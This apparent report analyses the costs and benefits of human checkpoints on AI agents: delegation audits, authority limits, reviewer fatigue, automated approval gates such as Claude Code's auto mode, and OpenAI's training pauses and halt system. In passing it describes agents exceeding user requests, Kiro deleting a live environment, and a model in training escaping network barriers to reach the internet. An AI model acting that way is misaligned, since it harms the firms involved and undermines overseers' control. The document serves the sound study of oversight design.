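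Excess permissions are harder to judge. An agent that hasn't used a permission for 90 days may not need it, or may need it only when the firm closes its books in December. An agent's permissions can also grow without anyone changing the agent. If a connected tool gains a new function, every agent that uses the tool may gain it too, so auditors have to check the tool's current functions rather than those it had when the firm approved it.

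### Who actually asks for such an audit

Most of the proposals supply tools for an audit without requiring one, so a firm could use those tools and never look at the results. The token designs show how to record, narrow or cancel a delegation chain. *Bounded Agents* adds ceilings that the system tracks during a task. Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, and South and colleagues recommend logging every login, permission decision and agent action.

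The eight-question checklist from Surapani and colleagues comes closest to a real audit. A firm must answer with evidence, such as a log extract or a test result, instead of an assurance. It must show that it can trace each important action to a named person, that the system produces this trail automatically, and that each sub-agent has less authority than the agent above it. But the checklist is for use before deployment. If a chain had two links at launch and gained three more over the following year, the checklist would miss the new links unless the firm repeated it.

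IMDA's catalogue and its advice to record delegations would give a firm most of the data for the four measures. But IMDA doesn't ask firms to report how deep their delegation chains go, and neither do Surapani, South or Tomašev and their colleagues. The law adds little. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Surapani and colleagues note that it requires traceability without specifying how to achieve it. The invoice agent also isn't high-risk under the Act.

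### How much of this works today

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems are usually built around a single individual and struggle with *recursive delegation*, in which agents create their own sub-agents. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a project at the US standards agency NIST and industry guidance both identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a barrier to enterprise adoption.

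The standards were at different stages when Surapani and colleagues reviewed them in August 2026. The method for exchanging one token for a narrower one is a published internet standard. OAuth 2.1, on which many agent systems rely, was still a draft. AIMS, the draft that covers the largest part of the problem, was an individual submission that no standards working group had adopted. The widely used Model Context Protocol governs the link between an agent's software and a tool, but not a chain of several agents.

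Products have similar gaps. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents. When one Bedrock agent calls another, the second works under permissions that the firm has granted to a role, not under a narrowed version of what the user delegated. The same arrangement let the record-editing sub-agent change a bank account. The researchers found no documented implementation for chains that cross between companies.

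A firm can therefore audit delegation reasonably well within its own systems if it controls all the agents and builds some of the tools itself, but there is little evidence about how well this works in practice. Surapani and colleagues rate the designs that combine identity, narrowing of authority and a record of each hand-off as somewhere between a concept and a prototype. Nobody seems to have measured whether firms that audit delegation suffer fewer losses.

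### Whether depth is the right measure

Depth doesn't measure how much power the agents have. An invoice agent at depth 1 that can change bank details and pay any amount is far more dangerous than a chain of six agents that can only read price lists. Depth also doesn't measure how many agents are working in parallel. An agent that hands work to 200 others at the same time adds only one link to the chain, but no manager could follow what all 200 are doing.

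A strict limit on depth could even make matters worse. If the firm allowed no more than two hand-offs, its easiest way to comply would be to let the checking agent edit records. A forged email would then need to fool one fewer agent. Combining the two roles would also conflict with IMDA's advice to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent.

*Bounded Agents* gives each task a budget with six ceilings, which cover depth, the total damage the chain could do, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the combination of different areas of work, and computing costs. The ceilings can only fall as the task moves down the chain. If the invoice task came with a ceiling of zero changes to bank details, the theft would fail at any depth. A firm that can track only one figure would do better to count the irreversible actions agents take without a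 person's decision than to count hand-offs.

Depth is still a useful trigger for human attention, because a condition can be lost each time authority is passed on. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority. Accepting liability is meaningful only if a company with money stands behind the agent. Inside a single firm, the remaining option is to ask for fresh authority, which is a human checkpoint. This helps only if the manager can understand what the chain is about to do. Otherwise the manager becomes a "moral crumple zone", a term Tomašev and colleagues borrow from earlier research for a person who takes the blame without having had real control.

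*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a mathematical way to divide blame for an error among the agents in a chain, instead of counting links. This could help engineers find the agent that needs fixing. But assigning 40% of the blame to a software agent doesn't determine which person should have prevented the theft.

### Decisions that move away from people over years

All four measures could look good while people lose influence over the business. Suppose this year the purchasing manager chooses suppliers, the accounts manager approves large payments and the finance director sets the agent's limits. Three years later, agents choose the suppliers, approve most large payments and draft the limits, which the finance director signs once a year. Depth may be unchanged, every action still traces to a named person, every agent has an owner, and no permission exceeds its task because the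 firm has redefined the tasks.

Safin and Balta point out that a system can become more autonomous without any change to the main agent, when a sub-agent takes over a step that a person used to handle. A depth audit would record one more hand-off, but it wouldn't distinguish a sub-agent that replaced a person from one that took over part of another agent's work.

People can also appear in a chain without authority over it. Tomašev and colleagues discuss agents that assign work to humans, as software already does for delivery drivers. If the checking agent asks a clerk to phone the supplier and read out an account number, the log shows a human in the chain, but the clerk is following the agent's instruction. The clerk's call would still count as oversight in an audit that counts human participation.

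To detect the shift, a firm would need to follow the same decisions from year to year. It could list 20 that matter, such as choosing a major supplier, changing prices, refusing credit and raising an agent's spending limit. For each one it would record who proposed the outcome, whether a person could have refused it, and how often a person changed it. The list would have to stay fixed even when the firm reorganises its work, or decisions would drop off it as agents took them over. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, but they would track it across the whole economy. The identity and token proposals include no such measure.

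## What checkpoints cost a firm and what they save

A firm pays for a checkpoint in staff time and delay, and gets back only the losses that the checkpoint prevents. For a single action, human review is worth its cost if

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k* + *w*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss that the firm couldn't repair afterwards, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *k* the cost of the reviewer's time and *w* the cost of waiting. *L* is the firm's own loss, so harm to outsiders counts only if it comes back as a fine, a lawsuit or lost business.

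*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. It cautions that reviewers differ in skill, queues add delay and review can introduce new errors. If a reviewer holds up good payments, for instance, the cost belongs on the right side of the rule.

### A two-minute review

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $20,000 loss, for an expected loss of $20 per action. Reviewing it takes two minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, or $2, and waiting for the review costs nothing. These figures are assumptions, but the catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

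| Reviewer | Harm caught | Value of a $2 review | Loss at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fresh, no gate** | 17% | $3.40 | About $11,800 |
| **After 50 prompts, no gate** | 5% | $1.00 | $40,000 |
| **Behind an automated gate** | 0.6 percentage points more than the gate alone | $0.11 | About $350,000 |

Review breaks even at a catch rate of 10%. The fresh reviewer exceeds that rate, but the tired one falls below it and isn't worth paying for, even though both spend two minutes on the same kind of action.

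The value of a review is proportional to each input. If the firm could recover half of the money, the fresh reviewer's work would be worth $1.70, less than it costs. If waiting cost $4 per action, the reviewer would have to catch 30% of the harm to break even. The assumed risk is also high. A firm that took 5,000 such actions a day would expect to lose $100,000 daily without review, and would presumably switch the agent off. The example therefore fits a small class of risky actions much better than an agent's ordinary work.

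Under this rule, the invoice agent's large payments are worth checking but its small ones are not. The small payments average $600. Even if 1% of them were bad and the firm never got the money back, a fresh reviewer would save only $1.02 per payment at a cost of $2. For an $80,000 invoice, suppose the chance of forgery is 0.5% and the accounts manager catches half of the forgeries by phoning the supplier, a ten-minute call that costs $10. The call then saves an average of $200. If forgery were ten times rarer, the call would still save $20, twice its cost.

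This is also a reason to doubt Microsoft's suggestion that a person review any case where the AI's confidence is below 90%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that no single confidence threshold suits items with different losses. If a review costs $2 and catches 17% of errors, a 90% threshold is right when an error would lose the firm about $118. For a $600 payment the threshold should be about 98%, and for an $80,000 payment it should be so close to 100% that the firm may as well review every one.

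### What a person adds behind a gate

In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's automated gate blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which would be worth $17.80 per action in the example. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, people refused only six that the gate had allowed, which gives the 0.6 points and the 11 cents. Because six is a small number, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 points, which puts the break-even loss between about $160,000 and $960,000. Few single actions in an office could lose even $160,000.

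The gate itself costs very little to run. Anthropic says it adds a small number of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) to each action, and the company has stopped charging for them on most of its plans for individuals and small teams.

But the 11 cents doesn't include the value of what a reviewer can learn from other sources. If the accounts manager's phone call stopped an extra 10% of forgeries that a gate had missed, it would still be worth $40 on the $80,000 invoice under the same assumptions. A firm with a good gate should therefore pay people to make checks the gate can't, instead of repeating the one it already makes.

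If a firm keeps a reviewer, a better display is probably worth the money. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took 17 seconds longer with a display that showed an action's consequences than with a bare description, which costs 28 cents at $60 an hour. They refused 76% of malicious requests with the display, up from 45%, an improvement worth about $6 in the example. They also refused 6 percentage points more of the legitimate requests, which adds about 59 cents if each refusal leads to a $10 phone call. The display would still break even if the $6 gain shrank to a seventh of its size in real work. However, it is more tiring to use, and volunteers rated the workload at 43 out of 100, against 27 for the bare description.

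Displays can also save people time without helping them catch more errors, as a new interface did in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. This is still a gain under the break-even rule, because *k* falls and *c* stays the same, as long as the extra confidence the interface gave people doesn't make them careless later.

### When the reviewers run out of time

At 30 seconds each, 5,000 actions a day take almost 42 hours to review. If a person can review actions for six hours a day, the firm needs seven reviewers and pays about $2,500 daily. Thirty seconds is slightly optimistic, because the volunteers who saw full evidence took 33 to 39 seconds.

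Seven people could get through the queue, but each would handle more than 700 requests a day, and Anthropic's testers caught only 5% after the first 50. To keep everyone below 50, the firm would need 100 reviewers, each spending 25 minutes a day. Spreading the work costs no more in wages, but it interrupts 100 people.

A review costs the firm more than the reviewer's time, because it also tires the reviewer and makes later catches less likely. Suppose the firm adds one harmless request at the start of a session, before 50 risky ones. The reviewer then sees each risky request one place later, and expected catches fall by a total of 0.12, the difference between the catch rate at the start (17%) and at the end (5%). At $20 of expected loss per risky action, the extra request costs $2.40 in missed harm, which is more than the $2 in wages. This estimate assumes that fatigue explains the whole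 decline in the testers' catch rate, which the experiment doesn't establish.

A firm short of reviewers should therefore start with the actions where a minute of review prevents the largest expected loss and stop when the reviewers' time runs out, even if some of the remaining actions pass the break-even rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each risk tier. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. This makes the shortage visible; without a limit, reviewers are likely to respond by reading faster.

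Most firms will probably reduce the number of approval requests that reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the agent's sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. A second AI model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If each request took a person two minutes, human review would fall from 24 hours to six minutes.

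The saving comes with some missed harm. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing model caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent did more than the user wanted, and the company warns that the model does not guarantee security. Still, a person reviewing their 700th request would have to be unusually attentive to do better.

### Review's rising share of the cost

If an agent's work costs $1.00 per task and review costs $2.00, review makes up 67% of the total. If the agent's cost then falls to $0.10, review makes up 95%, and the total cost of a reviewed task falls only from $3.00 to $2.10. The cost of an unreviewed task falls from a third of the cost of a reviewed one to less than a twentieth.

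*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy based on the difference between the cost of automating work and the cost of verifying it. The cost of automation keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verification depends on human time. The range of tasks that agents can do therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check, and deploying unchecked agents becomes the profitable choice for a firm.

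Review already takes most of the time in some professional work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, found that an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work, at a cost of $86. The experts took 404 minutes to do a task themselves, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, took about 4.5 minutes to draft it. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that with review of every draft, the work can go at most 3.6 times as fast as before, even if every draft is perfect. A model that answered instantly would only raise the limit to 3.7. The calculation uses GDPval's grading time as an estimate of ordinary review time, and a manager who knows the subject might be quicker.

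However, a firm's bill for agents can rise even as the price of the same AI work falls, because the firm buys more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and from under $2 to about $19 per code change. Part of the increase came from developers switching from another tool whose cost the figures omit, and the changes also got larger. If reviewing a change cost a steady $10, review's share of the combined cost of AI and review would have fallen from about 86% to 34%.

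The share is a poor guide to whether review is worth buying, because the break-even rule doesn't include the agent's cost. A $2 review that prevents $3.40 of losses is worth buying whether the agent costs a dollar or a cent. But if a safer agent cut the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.01%, the fresh reviewer would prevent only 34 cents of losses, and the review would no longer be worth $2.

Lijo gives a formula for the point at which checking should stop. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes and letting it out costs *D* minutes, checking stops paying below an error rate of

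*q*† = κ ÷ (*D* − *R*)

If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with once it gets out, the threshold error rate is about 0.85%. Above that rate, a reviewer who minimises total time responds to a better agent by checking less, so 0.85% of the work still goes out with errors. In this model, better agents make the work faster but not more reliable until they are good enough to need no checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people search for errors.

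A firm needs 352 audited actions without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that an agent is below the threshold in Lijo's example. For the two-minute review with a 17% catch rate, the break-even chance of harm is 0.059%, so the firm would need about 5,100. The audits have to be much more careful than the reviews they would replace, because a clean result from an auditor who misses 83% of the harm is very weak evidence.

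### What firms and researchers have measured

The best-known figure for what a firm gains by dropping approval prompts comes from Anthropic. Among its business customers, developers who use the automated gate ship about 25% more code changes than those who don't. But developers chose whether to use the gate, and busy ones may be more likely to switch, so the gate may not explain the whole difference. The number of changes also doesn't measure their value. A much smaller gain would still matter. If the gate raised the output of an engineer who costs $60 an hour by 5%, that would be worth $3 an hour, about what 26 human reviews behind a gate cost in the earlier example.

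Nobody seems to have randomly assigned companies to keep or drop human review and then measured their losses. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of code changes there grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of fixes.

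That is some evidence that the company lost little by reviewing less. Reversals are a crude measure, though, because they miss outages, security holes and hard-to-maintain code. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports much worse results from the analytics company Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams adopted more AI. Incidents per code change rose by 243%, and the median review took more than five times as long. Those teams changed many things at once, so their incidents can't be attributed to weaker review. The two sets of figures mostly show that a firm has to count its own incidents, because incidents could rise while reversals stay low.

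*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' changes to popular open-source projects needed no more follow-up work per line than human ones, perhaps because people give agents small, well-defined tasks. It also found that human attention is becoming the bottleneck. *The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that firms which keep human review of AI-written code lose the productivity gain and get no real assurance. That is a reasonable worry about reviewing every change, but it hardly applies to a checkpoint that a manager uses 40 times a year.

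In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the request, to participants for approval.

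| | Approved all 18 actions | Approved the ten that the model passed on |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrequested actions blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| **Required actions completed** | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| **Time spent** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |

Full approval stopped about 0.4 more unrequested actions per person, but it also stopped about 0.3 more required ones and took 22 seconds longer. The groups had only 34 and 44 people, so these differences could be due to chance. Full approval didn't visibly tire people, but it involved only 18 requests, far fewer than the 50 or more at which Anthropic's testers did worst.

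Automated review can waste money too. Lijo had a cheap AI model write drafts for a stronger model to review, and compared this with the stronger model working alone. The pair cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long, and the reviewer corrected nothing, because the drafts contained no errors. In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. It then skipped most of its checks and let wrong figures through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Based on the times in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. A firm that underestimates its agent's error rate could likewise have its human reviewers check too little.

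### The four proposals compared

The four kinds of proposal cost a firm money at different times. A firm pays for review each time an agent acts, and for software limits mostly at the start. The dollar figures below are for the invoice firm and are based on the assumptions already given. They also assume that an audit covers 200 payments and that tracing each one takes ten minutes.

| Proposal | Running cost | Delay | Set-up cost | Benefit to the firm |
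|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Review tiers** | About $2 per reviewed action, more if reviewers tire | Minutes to hours for reviewed actions, none for the rest | Low: staff sort the types of action | Stops some large losses and frees reviewers from routine work |
| **Reversibility requirements** | Storage, recovery tests and lost discounts ($240 a day for a 24-hour hold) | None for snapshots, a day for held payments | Moderate | Reduces the loss from errors that somebody finds in time |
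| **Authority limits** | Close to zero per action, plus the cost of wrongly blocked work | Under a second | High | Caps the largest possible loss, even if nobody notices the error |
| **Delegation audits** | About $2,000 per audit | None | High: separate identities and joined-up logs | Indirect: finds excess permissions and speeds up investigations |

Most of the work of setting up authority limits is deciding what they should be. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) lists what a firm has to specify: the tools, data and outside services each agent may use, how much it may decide alone, where a person must approve, whether it may create other agents, and its budgets. In one of the paper's sample specifications, a coordinating agent may create up to three sub-agents, and the whole run is limited to $1 and three minutes. All the relevant traffic also has to pass through the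 software that enforces the limits, so the firm may have to rebuild old connections. Checks that use an AI model add delay and cost that fixed rules don't.

Suppose setting up authority limits takes 500 hours, or $30,000. For a firm that makes 400 payments a day, that is 10 cents per payment over three years, or 300,000 payments. Reviewing every payment instead would cost more than $30,000 after 15,000 payments, which the firm would reach in less than eight weeks. A firm with 2,000 payments a year would pay $5 per payment for the same limits over three years. It would do better with a clerk and the simple spending cap that its bank already offers. Authority limits therefore favour large firms, unless software vendors build them in and spread the cost over many customers.

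Rules written in advance save a firm time only if they allow or forbid an action outright; otherwise someone still has to review it. A third group in Yan's study wrote their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Their total time barely fell, to 129 seconds, and they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who approved every action.

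Review tiers are the cheapest to start, so they are probably the natural first step. But the money a firm saves by automating shouldn't count as a benefit of the tiers. Dayos, for example, saved $121,000 a year by cancelling software licences. Delegation audits are the hardest to justify from a firm's own accounts. At $2,000 a quarter, they would have to prevent one $80,000 loss every ten years to break even, before counting the cost of the identities and logs. That is quite possible in a firm with hundreds of agents, but a prevented loss won't appear in the accounts.

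A firm also can't add up the benefits of the four proposals, because each one changes what the others are worth. If a supplier cap reduces the possible loss from $20,000 to $5,000, the value of the fresh reviewer's work falls from $3.40 to 85 cents. A tested way to recover money lowers that value further. It makes sense to set the cheap limits first, then work out the remaining loss for each class of action, and pay for human review only where that loss is still large.

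## Whether firms keep checkpoints when competitors drop them

A firm that pays for human review only where its own remaining losses are large leaves out some of the harm its agents do to other people. It also leaves out the customers it may lose to a rival that has dropped the same review and delivers sooner. Both factors give the firm a reason to drop checkpoints even when their total benefit to society exceeds their cost.

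### Adding outsiders and rivals

Suppose a checkpoint costs a firm $400,000 a year and prevents annual losses of $300,000 to the firm and $500,000 to other people. The checkpoint is worth having for everyone together, since it prevents $800,000 in losses. But the firm recovers only $300,000 of the $400,000 it spends, so it drops the checkpoint.

Now suppose that dropping it also wins customers from a rival, worth 2 in profit. Keeping the checkpoint then costs the firm 6 in effect and still saves it only 3. The law can close the gap by making the firm pay for part of the outside harm, through damages or fines. The firm keeps the checkpoint when

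*b* + *x* ≥ *k* + *m*

where *b* is the firm's own losses that the checkpoint prevents, *x* the part of the outside harm that the firm would have to pay for, *k* the cost of the checkpoint and *m* the profit from customers that the firm would win by dropping it. With these numbers *x* has to be at least 3, which is 60% of the harm to others. The customers don't change the total for everyone, because one firm's gain is the other's loss.

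With two identical firms, whether they keep the checkpoint depends on how much of the outside harm each one pays for. The table shows the yearly change in profit compared with both firms keeping the checkpoint. A firm that keeps the checkpoint while its rival drops it loses 2.

| Outside harm the firm pays for | If both drop the checkpoint | If one firm alone drops it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
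| **0** | +1 each | +3 for that firm | Both drop it and are better off |
| **2** | −1 each | +1 for that firm | Both drop it and are worse off |
| **4** | −3 each | −1 for that firm | Both keep it |

In the first row the firms would oppose a law requiring the checkpoint, because dropping it saves them money and outsiders bear the harm. In the second row each firm would still drop the checkpoint, but both would welcome a rule that bound them equally. Liability too weak to make firms keep a checkpoint can therefore still lead them to support regulation.

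The 2 for customers is the least reliable number in the example, because customers may care about safety as well as speed. If dropping the checkpoint lost the firm business worth 2, *m* would be −2, and the firm would keep the checkpoint even if it faced no liability.

### Harm that comes back to the firm

A firm can be made to pay only for harm that people notice, trace to the firm and prove. If they do this for half of the harm, the firm in the example pays 2.5 and still drops the checkpoint, unless courts award 20% more than the damage. If they do so for only a tenth, courts would have to award six times the damage for the firm to keep the checkpoint.

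Delay also weakens liability. A firm that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats a bill of 5 due in ten years as a cost of about 1.9 today. Even full compensation would then count for less than 3, and the managers who dropped the checkpoint may have left before the bill is due.

Competition should therefore do more damage to checkpoints against harms that are slow or spread thinly than to checkpoints against fast, visible losses to the firm itself. If the invoice agent pays a forged $80,000 invoice, the firm loses its own money and usually finds out within weeks. An online shop that goes down loses sales within minutes. A wrongly refused loan mostly hurts the applicant, who may never learn that a careful loan officer would have approved it. If thousands of firms stop training bookkeepers, the loss is spread over a whole society and nobody can sue for it. Kulveit and colleagues' gradual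 disempowerment is another harm of this kind.

### From prompts to an automated default

By June 2026, before Anthropic changed the default, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. Anthropic also found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost anything. The habit was spreading by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

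Those figures describe choices by individual users, and developers can tire of clicking and stop even without pressure from competitors. But the figures show how quickly people can stop using a checkpoint that is still the official default.

That default was asking. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, its automated gate, it called its existing rule of asking before every file change and shell command "purposefully conservative", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode went from a trial option to the default in less than five months:

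| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| **24 March** | Trial option on the Team plan |
| **30 May** | Customers who use Claude Code through three large cloud platforms can opt in |
| **10 July** | Available to all Claude Code users |
| **14 August** | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| **Late October** | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans |

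The cloud platforms followed a similar course. From 11 July, their customers no longer had to turn on a special setting before choosing auto mode, according to Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock*.

Large companies have had more time. On 7 August Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode the default for its Enterprise customers "in the coming month". As of 22 October it had not yet done so, and it promised to email administrators before the change. Until then, an Enterprise customer gets auto mode only if somebody there chooses it, and its administrators can set a default for everyone or turn the mode off. Some firms have already made auto mode the default themselves. Garner Health, for instance, did so for all 550 of its employees.

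Whether this counts as erosion depends on what users did before. At the payroll company Gusto, approval fatigue had been leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely. For them, an automated gate is stricter than that, and about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May include a blocked action. Auto mode also overrides the very broad personal rules that let commands skip review. But users who did read the prompts no longer decide on each action themselves. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, people still review the agent's finished code, so the checkpoint has moved to a later stage.

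Competition is at most part of the explanation. Anthropic gives safety as the main reason for the change, and in its experiment the human reviewer added almost nothing to the gate. In terms of the model, the prompts saved the firm itself little, so dropping them made sense even without a rival. Anthropic also advertises higher output, and OpenAI offers a similar automated reviewer for its coding agent. A vendor that kept the prompts would probably have lost some customers to one that dropped them.

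### What sellers of agents disclose

Many business products let agents run without a human checkpoint from the start, so firms don't have to remove one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, including 13 platforms for automating business work. Once deployed, six could carry out tasks with no human involvement: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. Events such as a new email or a database change trigger them.

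Four agents had no documented way for a user to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. IBM watsonx and n8n are on both lists. Some other business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw one from service, but not halt a single run. A firm that had to choose between letting a faulty payment run continue and shutting down all its agents might wait too long.

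These findings are limited because Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and didn't test how the agents behave. A product may have a stop button that isn't in its documentation, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. Customers can also add approvals on these platforms. HubSpot Breeze requires approval of actions by default, although customers can set up agents that run in the background without it. The index also describes only one moment, and comparing it with the 2024 edition wouldn't show whether controls are getting weaker, because the researchers changed their selection criteria.

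The index gives better evidence that buyers can't easily tell a careful product from a careless one. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Only five agents had no compliance certificates, but the usual ones, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, mostly concern information security. They help a buyer judge how a vendor guards its data, but are little help in judging how often the agent takes a harmful action or whether a person can interrupt it. HubSpot had an outside company try to break into its product, but published neither the method nor the results.

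This affects competition because a vendor pays for a checkpoint whether or not buyers can see it. If they can't, the careful vendor has higher costs and no extra customers, so *m* stays positive even in a market where most buyers would pay for safety. The researchers conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that policymakers may need to require disclosure.

### Amazon after its outages

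Reports about Amazon are the best-known sign of movement in the other direction, though the company disputes much of their content. In the first case, from December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, by deleting and recreating part of its environment, according to the Financial Times, as summarised in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026).

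Amazon blames the December interruption on a person who had set up access controls wrongly, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. It says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also calls a claim about a second AWS incident "entirely false". In GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*, an AWS spokesperson says this second event happened elsewhere in Amazon. Although Amazon denies that AI was at fault in the December interruption, it added safeguards afterward, including "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a second person to review developers' access to live systems.

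In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. One of them kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in an email that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to a Financial Times account cited in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Internal documents described by several outlets also set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, meant to add "controlled friction" to software changes (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*).

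Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Roytburg reports that a document for the meeting about the outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The accounts may be partly compatible, since a reset could slow down every change to a critical system without singling out AI. The sign-off rule remains disputed, so it is not an established case of a firm reinstating human approval.

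The undisputed part fits the model fairly well. An online shop that can't take orders loses its own money at once, so it has a strong reason to add review even when its rivals don't. But the peer review and the reported reset each came after an incident. Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026 while it increased its spending on AI. If some of those people were experienced enough to judge a risky change, each remaining reviewer has more to read. A 90-day measure also ends unless somebody renews it.

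### OpenAI's pauses and review gates

OpenAI has added stricter controls than Amazon and has described their drawbacks. Most of them protect the company's own research, where its newest models write and run code before customers get them. In July 2026, an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed OpenAI that it couldn't rely on a sandbox alone to contain such models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It did so partly because it also had early evidence that its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

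Under its new rules from that period, OpenAI expects the responsible staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, so a rival that did no monitoring would save $20 million for every $100 million of such computing, before counting the delays.

On 20 September, a configuration error let a model in training get past OpenAI's network barriers and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no such training run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk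 like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Two kinds of control followed in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one of them, a set of gates at OpenAI. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company accepts that this slows its releases, and says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time. Each gate is a checkpoint on authority, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision.

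*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the other control, a halt system called Control Room. Each research job gets an identification number, which the software that runs the models checks before producing any output. When a person or monitoring program orders a halt, Control Room marks the job as terminated and refuses all its later requests. This takes at most 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so an agent can't avoid a halt by disabling it. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

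The 35 seconds start only when the order to halt arrives, so Control Room would not have shortened the time people took to decide in the earlier OpenAI incident, where a flagged run continued for two and a half hours under review. Monitoring software can also order a halt without a human decision, which makes Control Room a stop control rather than a checkpoint.

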